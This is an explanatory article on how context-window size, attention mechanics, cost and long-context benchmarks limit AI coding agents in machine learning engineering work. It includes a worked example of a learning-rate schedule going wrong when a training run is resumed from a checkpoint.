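# Long context and large codebases as a limit on AI help in machine learning engineering

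## Codebases, configurations and experiment records as input to a model

Machine learning engineers build, train and maintain machine learning models. They write software, run long and expensive computations, and keep records of how those went. Language models now help with much of this work, but how far they can help depends partly on how much of a project they can take in. A large project may have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, configuration files that override one another, and records of hundreds of past training runs. Longer inputs and better search may be removing this limit, though some of it might remain at any input length.

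### Tokens, windows and agents

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token is usually a few characters of code, or about three-quarters of an English word by the rule of thumb in *The Context Window*, an introductory article. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at one time, as stated by its developer. Instructions, files and the conversation so far all count against it, because the model reprocesses everything each time it replies. Google's *Long context*, a guide for programmers, compares the window to short-term memory. A model also has what it learned in training, but that will not include a company's private code or a run that crashed last month.

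Context windows grew quickly for a few years, from 2,048 tokens in GPT-3 (2020) to 128,000 in GPT-4 Turbo (late 2023) and a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro soon after. Since then the largest developers have mostly stayed near that size. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for example, has a window of 1,048,576 tokens, according to a table by AI Toolbox, a third-party site. Smaller companies offer more. In July 2026 the startup Refiant launched a model with a window of 10 million tokens, according to SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026). These figures measure how much text a model accepts. Its effective context length, the longest input on which it still performs a given task to a stated standard, can be much shorter and varies by task.

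A coding agent is a model that works in a loop, reading files, running commands and editing code. The harness is the software that gives the model these tools and decides what enters its context window. Retrieval means choosing part of a larger store of text to put into the window. In the older form of retrieval, a separate program picks out passages that look relevant before the model starts. In agentic search, the agent itself lists folders, searches for names and opens files, using what it finds to decide where to look next. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a mixture of the two in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where the harness loads a file of project notes at the start and the agent finds the rest with ordinary search commands. When a long session has nearly filled the window, the harness can also replace the earlier part with a summary. This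 is called compaction, and the summary may omit a detail that matters later.

An agent can work on a repository (a project's code, configuration, tests, documentation and change history) without having all of it in the context window. How well this works depends on what the agent needs to know to make each change.

### What one change involves

Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's open library for training large language models, is a fair example of the code involved. Its front page, *Megatron-LM and Megatron Core*, lists separate folders for model definitions, datasets, optimizers, training scripts and tests. Several more hold the code for distributed training, which splits one model and its data across many processors. NVIDIA has benchmarked the library on 6,144 processors at once. An engineer who changes one setting may have to consider several of these folders and also non-code material, including configuration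 files, checkpoints (saved states from which a run can resume), logs and the results of earlier runs.

Configuration is harder to read than it looks. Many projects use Hydra, a tool that builds one final configuration out of many small files. When several files set the same value, the last one wins, as Hydra's *The Defaults List* explains, and a user can still override the choice from the command line. Which file comes last can itself change. In an example from Hydra's *Changes to default composition order*, the main file sets a value to 10 and a second file sets it to 20. Version 1.0 of Hydra produces 20 from these two files, and version 1.1 produces 10. Someone who has read every line of both files still does not know the answer without the version number. (The cure is cheap, since one command prints the final configuration, but the engineer or agent has to think of running it.)

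Now take a particular change. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. Hugging Face's *Optimizers and schedulers* gives the division of labour: an optimizer updates the weights, and a scheduler adjusts the learning rate at each step. A common schedule raises the rate in a straight line during a warmup and then lowers it along a cosine curve. In NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_automodel.optim.scheduler* (2025), the rate at step n after the warmup is

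minimum + (maximum − minimum) × ½ × (1 + cos(π × (n − W) / (D − W)))

where W is the last warmup step and D is the step at which the decay ends. After step D the rate stays at the minimum.

Suppose an engineer has a training run with a maximum learning rate of 0.0003, a minimum of 0.00003, a warmup of 2,000 steps and a planned length of 100,000 steps. The run is going well at step 60,000, so she decides to double its length. She changes the number of training steps in the configuration to 200,000 and resumes from the checkpoint. This also stretches the learning rate schedule, although she didn't edit it directly, because she never set the length of the decay. NVIDIA's *Optimizer and Scheduler Configuration* gives the number of training steps as the default for that length.

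What happens next depends on two flags in the script that resumes the run, because the checkpoint holds the old schedule.

- If the flag for using the checkpoint's values is on, the old schedule stays in force and a line in the log is the only sign of it. The rate reaches its minimum at step 100,000, and the whole second half of the run trains at 0.00003. Under the stretched schedule the rate at step 100,000 would have been about 0.000167, more than five times as high.
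- If the override flag is on, the new schedule applies. At step 60,000 the rate jumps from about 0.000127 to about 0.000247.
- If both flags are off, the program compares the two schedules, finds that they differ and stops with an error.

If the engineer set neither flag, the outcome depends on the defaults. In NVIDIA's configuration guide, both flags are off by default, so the run stops. But NVIDIA's *core.optimizer_param_scheduler*, the reference page for the underlying scheduler in Megatron Core, lists the checkpoint flag as on by default. A script that calls the scheduler directly, bypassing the configuration layer, would keep the old schedule and continue running.

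Suppose also that a colleague trained the same model last month, and the run diverged (its error shot up and did not recover) while the learning rate was near 0.00025. The colleague explained the cause in a chat thread, but the code contains no warning about it. The most worrying outcome is then that the engineer's edit works as she intended, because it would return the rate to the range where the earlier run failed.

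The story is invented, but users have reported similar trouble with resumed runs. In *Resume Training with Lower Learning Rate*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user whose model had begun to diverge went back to the last stable checkpoint and passed in a lower learning rate. Loading the checkpoint overwrote the new rate with the old one, and the user spent a lot of time on further attempts before noticing. Zhang describes much the same problem with a different training library in *ST-Tahoe Finetuning Case Study Part 3*. Zhang set a new rate through Hydra, and the library then restored the old optimizer and scheduler from the checkpoint. Sometimes engineers need the old settings to set up the new run. NVIDIA instructs engineers who move a checkpoint from Megatron-LM to its NeMo framework to calculate the new run's length from the original run's warmup fraction and decay length, so they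 need a record of those values.

Settling the invented case requires only a configuration file, a scheduler of a few hundred lines, a resume script and one chat message, which together would probably come to well under 20,000 tokens. But this material is scattered over four or five places, one of them outside the repository.

### How much fits

Google's guide equates a million tokens with 50,000 lines of code at 80 characters a line, which works out to 20 tokens a line, or four characters a token. The developer of Fern, a long-context model, uses the same rate in equating 10 million tokens with about 500,000 lines, roughly the size of Megatron-LM. At that rate, a million-token window holds about a tenth of the library.

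The number of tokens per line varies because models split the same text into tokens differently, some programming languages are wordier than others, and few lines of code fill 80 characters. In Google's recorded demonstration *Problem solving across 100,633 lines of code* (2024), the code came to 816,511 tokens, or about 8 per line. Magic, a startup that announced a model with a 100-million-token window in 2024, equated that window with about 10 million lines, or about 10 tokens per line (quoted in Willison, 2024).

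| Tokens per line | Lines in a 1-million-token window | Tokens for 500,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (Google's guide) | 50,000 | 10 million |
| 10 (Magic) | 100,000 | 5 million |
| 8.1 (Google's demonstration) | about 123,000 | about 4.1 million |

These rates vary widely, but Megatron-LM is too big for a million-token window at any of them. It would fit in a 10-million-token window, though at the highest rate it would leave no room for anything else.

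Experiment records can be far larger than the code. If a run of 100,000 steps prints a line of 40 tokens every ten steps, its log has 10,000 lines and 400,000 tokens. Three such logs overflow a million-token window, and 300 of them come to 120 million tokens, more than even Magic's window would hold. But hardly anyone needs to read a log line by line. An engineer looks at a curve, and an agent can write a short script to extract the ten numbers it needs. Anthropic describes Claude Code handling large databases this way, with queries and commands that show only the beginning or end of a file. This works when the agent knows what to look for. A line that nobody thought to search for, such as the one recording that the checkpoint's schedule was in force, goes unread.

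### Four questions about the limit

The complaint that a model can't take in the whole project may refer to any of four problems, which have different remedies: the material doesn't fit in the context window, the model can't use what fits, it can't find what it needs, or nobody wrote the needed knowledge down. The evidence can address each problem separately.

The answers matter for how long the limit will last. Here, a barrier is contingent if ordinary progress in models, harnesses or record-keeping would remove it, and durable if it would remain even if models could hold and use all the recorded material. A weakness that troubled every model for a decade would still be contingent if a better model design would remove it.

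Whether a project fits in a model's context window depends mostly on their relative sizes. Fit stops being a barrier if windows outgrow projects, or if agents that see a small part of a repository at a time do as well as models that see all of it. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) gives some reason to expect the latter. It describes a team at OpenAI, at first of three engineers, that had the company's Codex agents write every line of a product over five months. The code reached about a million lines, or between 8 and 20 million tokens at the rates above, and the agents evidently did not need to see it all at once.

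Experiments that hold the task fixed and lengthen the input can test whether a model can use the material that fits in its context window. If the loss in performance from longer inputs shrinks with each generation of models, the limit is contingent and disappearing. If models keep improving on short inputs but the loss doesn't shrink, more of the same progress may not help, and the cause more likely lies in how current models process long inputs. Anthropic expects irrelevant material to reduce performance in context windows of every size for the foreseeable future. This is a developer's forecast about models roughly like today's, so it is evidence that the limit is hard to remove in such models, but not yet that it will outlast them.

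To measure how much poor searching limits a model, researchers can give it an oracle context, which contains exactly the material the task requires. Suppose an agent solves 40% of tasks when it has to search and 70% with the oracle context. Poor searching then accounts for roughly the 30-point difference, which better retrieval could recover. The 30% of tasks it still fails with the oracle context may be hard for reasons unrelated to the project's size, so it would be a mistake to count them as evidence of a context barrier.

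A lasting barrier can come only from knowledge that was never recorded, and much of that knowledge could be recorded. Lopopolo writes that anything an agent cannot reach while running "effectively doesn't exist" for it, including what is in chat threads and people's heads. His team therefore moved such knowledge into the repository. They first tried one giant instruction file, but it crowded out the task and went out of date, so they switched to a file of about 100 lines that points to a larger folder of documents, including plans with logs of the decisions made. This is a company's account of its own product, and the team began with an empty repository, so it had no years of undocumented decisions to recover. Lopopolo also warns against assuming that the results carry over to projects without a similar investment. Still, a team could file the colleague's chat message about the diverged run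 next to the run's log.

Even good record-keeping would not capture some of what engineers know. Experienced engineers may judge from the look of a loss curve that a run is in trouble and be unable to say how they know. To test whether this knowledge limits agents, one could give an agent a complete, well-kept record, check that it can find and use what is there, and compare its decisions with those of engineers who have worked on the project for years. If the engineers still chose better, and better records did not close the gap, that would be evidence of a lasting barrier. Other facts are missing from the record because nobody knows them yet. For example, an engineer and an agent would both have to run a model to find out whether training will stay stable when resumed from a particular checkpoint at a learning rate of 0.000247.

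## Why long inputs are costly and harder to use

Attention is the operation a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it processes the current one. It affects both whether a project fits in the context window and how well the model uses it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which rely on attention throughout. Because of how attention is calculated, longer inputs require more computation, and an important line can lose influence as more text surrounds it.

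### How attention picks out a token

Each layer of a transformer computes three vectors (lists of numbers) for every token. Roughly, the query encodes what information would help at this point in the text, the key encodes what kind of information the token carries, and the value is the information itself. Attention then takes three steps.

1. The model compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far. The score of token i is s_i = (q · k_i) / √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector.
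2. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: weight of token i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_n)).
3. The model multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

Many of these calculations, called heads, run side by side in each layer, and large models have dozens of layers.

Because the weights add up to 1, every extra token takes some weight from the others. In the invented case of the resumed training run, suppose one token in the colleague's chat message gives the learning rate at which the earlier run diverged. If that token has a score of 8 and every other token has a score of 0, their exponentials are about 2,981 and 1. The token's weight among 1,000 others is then 2,981 / 3,981, or 75%, and it falls quickly as more text is added.

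| Other tokens | Weight at a score of 8 | Score needed for a weight of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 23% | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 2.9% | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 14.9 |

The last column shows that the score has to rise by only 2.3 for each tenfold increase in length, and a model may learn to produce scores that high. Text that resembles the relevant token is harder to handle than unrelated text. Suppose the input has 1,000 unrelated tokens and 20 old configuration files, each with a learning rate that scores 7. The weight of the relevant token drops to about 12%, lower than it would be with 10,000 unrelated tokens. Raising all the scores together would not help against these near-copies, because the weight depends on the differences between scores. A folder of past experiments consists largely of near-copies, so it may be harder to use than its length suggests.

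### Position and distance

The calculation so far ignores order, so shuffling the earlier tokens would leave each one's weight unchanged. Developers therefore build position into the queries and keys, and most open models do so with rotary encoding. This method splits each query and key vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The rotations affect the score between a query and a key only through the difference in their angles, which depends on the distance between the two tokens. Some pairs rotate fast, which helps separate neighbouring tokens, while others rotate slowly enough to represent long distances.

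When a model trains only on short texts, its training doesn't include the larger angles that the slow pairs reach in longer texts. A setting called the base controls how fast the pairs turn. With a base of 1 million and vectors of 128 numbers, the slowest pair needs about 5 million tokens for a full turn. It turns 2.3 degrees over 32,768 tokens and 9.3 degrees over 131,072, so a model trained only on the shorter length could not have learned how to interpret the larger angle.

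The usual fix is to slow the rotation. *OctoLong* (Paul, Helm and colleagues, 2026) did this when extending the window of Qwen3, a family of open models, from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. It raised the base from 1 million to 10 million, so the slowest pair turns only about 1 degree over the new length. That is within the range of angles already covered in training, but the change also alters the angles at short distances, so the model needs further training. That training must also include practice in using distant text, because texts that can be continued from their last page or so do little to teach the model to look back 100,000 tokens, and most training texts may be of this kind.

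### What length costs

Attention computes a score between each token and every earlier one, so an input of n tokens requires about n²/2 scores per head. That is 5 billion scores for 100,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million, a hundredfold increase for ten times the text. The rest of the model's computation grows only in proportion to n, so attention is a small part of the total for short inputs. In a large model with vectors of 8,192 numbers between its layers, attention and the rest of the computation are about equal at 100,000 tokens, and attention takes the larger share beyond that.

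FlashAttention, the standard software for this step, saves memory by never storing the whole table of scores, but it still computes all of them. Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues, in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, timed it at 54 seconds for one attention layer and a million tokens on a single NVIDIA H100 processor. (They work for Subquadratic, a company that sells an alternative.)

Memory is the other cost. To avoid repeating the work for each new token, the server keeps the keys and values of all earlier ones. The memory this takes per token is

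2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, for each token. A million tokens take about 328 GB. Four processors with 80 GB each could not hold that for a single session, even before anyone loaded the model itself.

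Providers pass some of this on to customers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Cached input, whose keys and values the provider has kept from an earlier request, cost $0.40 per million. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra launch*, a page on a software directory, OpenAI doubles its input and cache rates and raises its output rate by half for the whole request once the input passes 272,000 tokens. A directory is a weak source, and OpenAI's list shows no such surcharge. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the same rule for the previous model, and the Japanese outlet Mynavi News reports that the new model's standard rates apply only to inputs under 272,000 tokens.

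Suppose an agent loads its material once and then takes 200 turns, writing 1,000 tokens in each. For simplicity, this example keeps the input size constant.

| | 100,000 tokens | 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the material into the cache | $1 | $18 |
| Rereading it from the cache 200 times | $8 | $144 |
| Output | $8 | $12 |
| Total | $17 | $174 |

The long session costs about ten times as much as the short one. Without the surcharge, it would cost $89. Without caching, the rereading alone would cost $160 in the short session and $2,880 in the long one.

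A change near the start of the input makes everything cached after that point useless, because a token's stored keys and values depend on the text before it. Compaction makes such a change. The cache also expires. The prices above cover 30 minutes of storage, so an agent that waits an hour for a training job pays another $18 to reload its 900,000 tokens. Twelve hours of storage would cost $36 for each load.

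Still, $174 is small compared with the cost of a large training run, and prices are falling. In October, OpenAI charged $2 per million cached tokens for long inputs to GPT-6 Astra, so the rereading would have cost $360. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* then announced a 60% cut in the cached price. People who use OpenAI's Codex agent through a ChatGPT account don't pay the surcharge. The price of long inputs looks like a contingent barrier, though a team with hundreds of agents would still notice it.

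### Cheaper forms of attention

One way to reduce computation is to skip most of the comparisons between tokens. In sliding-window attention, each token attends only to the last few thousand tokens before it, so computation grows in proportion to input length. But the window is chosen by position regardless of content, so the layer cannot attend directly to a relevant line 50,000 tokens back.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, selects tokens by content instead. In DeepSeek V3.2, a small component called the lightning indexer gives every earlier token a rough score. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, or about 0.2% of a million-token input. This also limits the dilution of attention weights, because only the selected tokens share them. But a token outside the selection gets no weight, even if it would have been useful.

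The indexer still scores every pair of tokens, so its computation grows with the square of the input length. Ramirez and colleagues calculate that it needs more computation than the main attention beyond about 52,000 tokens, and 16 times as much at a million. This estimate comes from a competitor. Even if it is correct, the design would still save computation, because the indexer does far less work per pair than full attention would. DeepSeek V4 also compresses the text before searching it, which saves more computation but can lose detail.

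Recurrent models drop the comparisons. They read the text in order and update a summary of fixed size, called the state, so the computation they need grows in proportion to length. But the summary loses detail, and these models are weak at reproducing earlier text exactly, which matters to an engineer who needs the precise value of a flag. Many developers therefore mix recurrent layers with a few layers of full attention, which brings back some of the quadratic growth in computation. The Chinese company MiniMax tried such hybrids and then returned to full attention for its M2 model. According to Ramirez and colleagues, the hybrids matched full attention on standard benchmarks but did worse, at larger scale, on reasoning that connects several pieces of information. Headline scores may therefore be a poor guide to how well these designs handle codebases, where changing one setting often requires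 this kind of reasoning.

Subquadratic claims that its model SubQ-1.1-Small avoids the trade-off. The model selects tokens by content, and the company says that the computation needed for this selection also grows only linearly with length. It reports a 64.5-fold reduction in attention computation at a million tokens. The team started from an existing open model with a 262,000-token window and extended the window in stages to 2 million, training the model further between stages. At 12 million tokens, the model found a single planted statement in 98% of trials.

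These are the company's own figures, and it has not published how the selection works. The 98% score at 12 million tokens means one miss in 50 trials of a test that hides one distinctive string in unrelated prose. Evidence on code is thinner, since the report gives a score for short contest problems but no standard benchmark result for work on a whole repository. According to the report, the versions of the model that scored best on MRCR, a test of finding items in a long conversation, were not consistently the best at reasoning about repositories, and pushing the score higher sometimes made the model worse at the team's practical checks. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ* gives a research score of 83 and a production score of 65.9 on MRCR, and describes only the production score as verified by a third party.

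Academic work on linear attention supports the more modest claim that the computation is feasible for millions of tokens. In *RACE Attention*, Joshi et al. matched or beat strong alternatives on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. They also processed 12 million tokens on one NVIDIA processor, but only in a single pass through one attention layer, which did not show whether a full model could make use of that much text.

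### Training on long code

If models handle long inputs badly partly because they have had too little training on them, better training data should help. OctoLong tests this idea on code. Paul and colleagues started from 92,000 Python files in 12,000 repositories. For each file, their software found the functions and classes it uses and fetched their definitions, including those in other repositories. It then did the same for the fetched code, for up to ten rounds or 128,000 tokens. The deepest definitions go first and the original file last, so the model has to use text from much earlier in the input to predict the file well.

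To check how much its texts depend on distant context, the OctoLong team counted the tokens near the end of each text that become much easier to predict when a model sees the whole text rather than only the preceding 2,000 tokens or so. These made up about 7% of the tokens in OctoLong's texts, compared with 1.8% in ordinary repositories and 0.9% in books.

The team then trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on about 50 billion tokens, 12% of them from OctoLong, followed by 10 billion tokens of instruction data. For comparison, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture of the same size, copied from an earlier recipe called ProLong.

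| Test | With OctoLong | ProLong mixture |
|---|---|---|
| LooGLE V2 (tracing calls and comparing versions of code) | 29.9 | 26.4 |
| LongCodeQA (questions about a repository) | 65.2 | 62.2 |
| RepoQA (finding a function from its description) | 64.8 | 61.6 |
| τ²-Bench (tasks with many tool calls) | 27.4 | 22.4 |
| LiveCodeBench V6 (short contest problems) | 20.8 | 19.7 |

Training on this mixture clearly helped, but it's less clear which part of the mixture was responsible. The abstract attributes the gain to the 12% from OctoLong, but the comparison changed the whole mixture. Books, for instance, fell from 30% of the ProLong mixture to under 10% of the new one. The score on short problems also rose, so some of the gain may be in general skill. Scores fell very little between inputs of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, which is more direct evidence about length. Even so, the trained model scored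 under 30 on LooGLE V2's code tasks, which are the closest of these tests to following one setting through a codebase.

Long training also lowered the score on short contest problems by about 3 points unless the team averaged the trained weights with a small share of the original ones. Subquadratic also found a tradeoff between long and short tasks. Paul and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that most leading models go through. The experiment suggests that part of the deficit is avoidable, at least in small models and up to 128,000 tokens.

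### What the proofs cover

In nearly all transformers, the softmax formula limits how much attention a single token can receive in a long input. If a token's score can exceed the others by at most G, its attention weight among n other tokens can be no more than 1 / (1 + n × exp(−G)). A trained model has fixed parameters and normally keeps its vectors within a fixed size, so G is bounded, and the largest possible attention weight falls towards zero as n grows. The argument fails for designs that raise scores as the input gets longer or include only a fixed number of tokens in the softmax.

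Transformers are also limited in how much sequential computation they can do, because each token passes through a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Assuming a widely believed conjecture, complexity theorists have proved that no transformer with ordinary numerical precision can track five values through an arbitrarily long series of swaps in a single pass. The limit goes away if the model can write down intermediate steps.

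A narrower proof shows that, if another standard conjecture holds, no method can compute ordinary attention on every input in much less than quadratic time. Subquadratic's claim doesn't conflict with this proof, because its model computes something other than ordinary attention.

Other limits hold only for particular designs. In a model with 40 layers and a sliding window of 4,096 tokens, information can travel at most about 164,000 tokens, because each layer carries it one window further. A recurrent model is limited by the size of its state. A million random tokens from a vocabulary of 131,072 contain 17 million bits, so a state smaller than about 2.1 MB must lose some of that information. Adding a few layers of full attention removes both limits.

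These results don't give the length at which a real model begins to miss things. The softmax bound depends heavily on G. If G is 8, a million other tokens leave at most 0.3% of the weight for the relevant one. If G is 20, they leave as much as 99.8%, and the bound has no practical effect until the input reaches hundreds of millions of tokens. The proofs also describe a model reading one input, often in the worst case, whereas an agent can search for a line without reading the rest and run a program to learn a variable's final value. A model can also fail when the proofs don't imply that it must. For example, it could overlook the colleague's message in an input of 20,000 tokens if it never learned in training to connect a chat thread with a scheduler setting.

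## Tests of finding and combining facts in long text

Researchers measure how well models use long inputs by planting known facts in the text and asking questions that depend on those facts. They can then lengthen the input while keeping the question the same. Early tests planted one sentence, and leading models now pass them easily. Harder tests plant several near-identical items, or facts the model must combine to answer the question, and results on these tests differ widely between models.

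### From one hidden fact to linked facts

In the first widely used test, the needle in a haystack, the tester hides one sentence in a long run of unrelated text and asks a question that the sentence answers. *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, by nrehiew, treats this as a check on whether the model can access its whole context window. A model that accepts a million tokens but was trained on only 4,000 at a time would probably fail. According to Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), the latest models had near-perfect scores on it by mid-2025. But the question usually repeats words from the hidden sentence, so passing takes little more than an ordinary text search.

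NVIDIA researchers extended the test in 2024 with RULER. BestHub's *Can Large Models Really Understand 1 M Tokens?* lists five abilities that RULER covers:

- finding one fact among many others
- ignoring planted facts that look like the answer
- following a value through a chain of variables
- counting or summarising information spread across the text
- returning every relevant item, where a simpler test would accept one

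The chain-of-variables task is the closest to engineering work. One line might set A to 0.0003, a line 50,000 tokens later might set B equal to A, and a third might set C equal to B. To name every variable with the value 0.0003, a model must find all three lines and connect them. An engineer does the same when tracing a learning rate back to its configuration file. RULER's original scores are mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced the models of 2024 several times, but companies still use its tasks to check new models.

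NoLiMa, from early 2025, removed the words shared by the question and the hidden sentence. One of its questions is "Which character has been to Helsinki?", and the hidden sentence mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. Answering requires knowing that the museum is in Helsinki. Models of the time did much worse on such pairs as the input grew. Chroma points out that 72.4% of NoLiMa's pairs need such outside knowledge, so the test measures that knowledge as well as the ability to find facts in long text. But if a model answers correctly in a short text and fails in a long one, it evidently has the knowledge, and the length is the likelier cause. Engineers' notes also often use different words from the search. A search for "diverged" will miss a colleague's message that the loss "went to NaN" (stopped being a valid number).

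Chroma describes two further tests. In Latent List, a model works out the result of a fixed number of Python list operations in an input padded with irrelevant code. Padding with operations that cancel each other out lowered scores more than padding with print statements did, so the kind of filler matters as well as the amount. AbsenceBench tests whether a model notices that a piece of text is missing, and scores there also fall with length. A configuration folder can pose similar problems, because one file may undo another and the important fact may be that nobody set a flag.

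### Chroma's test of length alone

Many tests with longer text also set harder tasks, so it is difficult to tell whether length or difficulty caused a failure. Chroma, a company that makes retrieval software, tried to separate the two by keeping the question the same and changing only the amount of surrounding text. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several sizes of Qwen3.

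For the main experiments, Chroma used two haystacks, one of essays by the investor Paul Graham and one of research papers. It wrote a question for each haystack and eight alternative needles for each question. All eight answered the question, but they varied in how closely they matched its meaning and wording. Chroma ran each combination at eight input lengths, with the needle in 11 positions. In all, it made 194,480 calls to the models.

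Every model did worse as the input grew, and accuracy fell faster when the needle was less similar to the question. In short inputs, the better models could answer the questions even when the needle was dissimilar, so the questions weren't too hard. The needle's position made no notable difference.

Chroma next added distractors, which are sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question. It asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the needle was to write every week. One distractor gave the best tip from a college professor, which was to write every day. Adding a single distractor lowered accuracy, adding four lowered it further, and the loss grew as the input got longer. This fits how attention works, since near-copies take attention weight from the relevant token much faster than unrelated text does.

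When they failed, Claude models tended to answer that they could not find the information, while GPT models had the highest rates of confident wrong answers. Both count as failures in the scores, but an engineer would much rather have an agent say it can't find the learning rate than give one from the wrong run.

All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the haystack into random order. Dilution alone would not predict this, because shuffling leaves the number of tokens and most of the words unchanged. Chroma has no explanation for the result. The effect might matter for code, which has a lot of structure, but the experiments used only prose.

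The most realistic comparison used LongMemEval, a set of questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Chroma gave the models 306 questions, once with the full chat history, averaging about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did significantly better with only the relevant parts. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes. It replied that the history didn't give the dates, although both were there. Letting the models reason before answering raised scores on both versions but did not close the gap.

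Chroma also had models copy lists of 25 to 10,000 words, each made of one repeated word with a single different word among the repeats. Accuracy fell as the lists grew, and some models began to write words that were not in the list. Because the output grew along with the input, the result reflects the length of the answer as much as the length of the input.

Chroma sells an alternative to filling the context window, so it benefits from results like these. But it published the code, and the test design isolates the effect of length well. The larger problem is that the models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones have improved a great deal on at least one harder test.

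### One item of MRCR v2

MRCR, short for multi-round coreference resolution, is a test that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2024. OpenAI maintains the version that most developers now report, and corrected it in December 2025. The hardest setting has eight needles.

In a possible test item, a user and an assistant have a conversation of 700,000 tokens, in which the user makes hundreds of requests for short pieces of writing. Eight of these requests are identical, "Write a poem about rain," and others are similar, such as requests for a poem about snow or a story about rain. At the end, the user asks for the sixth poem about rain. The model has to find the matching requests, leave out the similar ones, count to the sixth and copy that poem exactly. Searching for the words of the request returns eight equally good matches, which can be told apart only by their order. An engineer who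 wants the settings of the third run with a certain configuration faces a similar task.

The score for each item is a match ratio,

2 × M / T

where M is the number of characters that match in the answer and the correct poem, and T is the total number of characters in both. A perfect copy scores 1, and the wrong poem earns a little credit for chance overlap. The reported score is the average over all items, so 78% does not mean that the model got 78% of the items right.

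This also affects how to read low scores. A model that found all eight poems but could not determine their order would pick the right one an eighth of the time. If each wrong poem received a ratio of 0.05, the model would score about 17%.

The table gives scores on the longest standard range, about half a million to a million tokens. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers four of the models and includes figures from Context Arena, an independent site that runs the test. The score for Opus 4.7 comes from All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's next system card, and the score for GPT-5.5 from a news article reposted on SoylentNews.

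| Model | Score (%) | Who ran the test | Where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5 | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5 | Context Arena | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.6 | Context Arena | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0–78.3 | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2 | Anthropic | All Things How |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0 (range not stated) | Not stated | SoylentNews |
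| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3 | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Small differences in this table mean little because OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, while Anthropic averages five trials at a fixed setting. Scores also vary with who runs the test. On inputs of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 scored 63.9% in the independent run, while OpenAI reported 70.0%. For Gemini, the AI Central newsletter post *The million token models* gives 26.3% at a million tokens without naming the version, which is close to Context Arena's 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro.

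Length labels can also be misleading. Anthropic's "256K" column covers inputs of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, where Opus 4.6 scored 91.9% to 93.0%. OpenAI's shorter range for Astra covers 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, where Astra scored 100%. Comparing these scores directly would understate Astra's lead, because its inputs were about twice as long.

None of this can explain differences of 40 points or more. Sonnet 4.5 scored about as well as it would have by guessing among the eight poems, while Astra made few errors. But Sonnet 4.5 also had a problem other than length. It scored only 10.8% on the shorter range, which is below the level of guessing, so it must often have failed to return any of the eight poems properly.

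### Following links through a graph

MRCR requires a model to find and count, but not to reason from one fact to the next. GraphWalks, another test OpenAI published, is closer to tracing how one part of a codebase affects another. The input is a long list of one-way links between nodes named with random strings. In one task, the model must list a node's parents, the nodes that link to it. In the other, a breadth-first search, the model follows links outward from one node for a set number of steps. If A links to B and C, B links to D, and C links to D and E, then the nodes exactly two steps from A are D and E.

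If the nodes are files and the links are imports, the parents task is to find every file that imports a given file. To find everything that a changed function could break, an engineer needs the breadth-first version, following the links backwards.

The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct nodes that it found):

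F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, a model that answered D, E and F would have a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8.

Anthropic reports these scores, in percent, for inputs of about 256,000 tokens and about a million:

| Task | Model | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.0 | 50.2 | 30.8 |
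| Parents | Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.1 | 71.1 | 24.0 |
| Breadth-first search | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.9 | 25.6 | 19.3 |
| Breadth-first search | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.5 | 41.2 | 20.3 |

Opus 4.6 scored much higher than Sonnet 4.5 at both lengths, but on breadth-first search its score fell by about as many points with the longer input. As a share of the score on the shorter input, its loss was smaller, at 33% compared with 43% for Sonnet 4.5. Whether the newer model handles length better on this task therefore depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share. The two models also belong to different product lines, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between generations.

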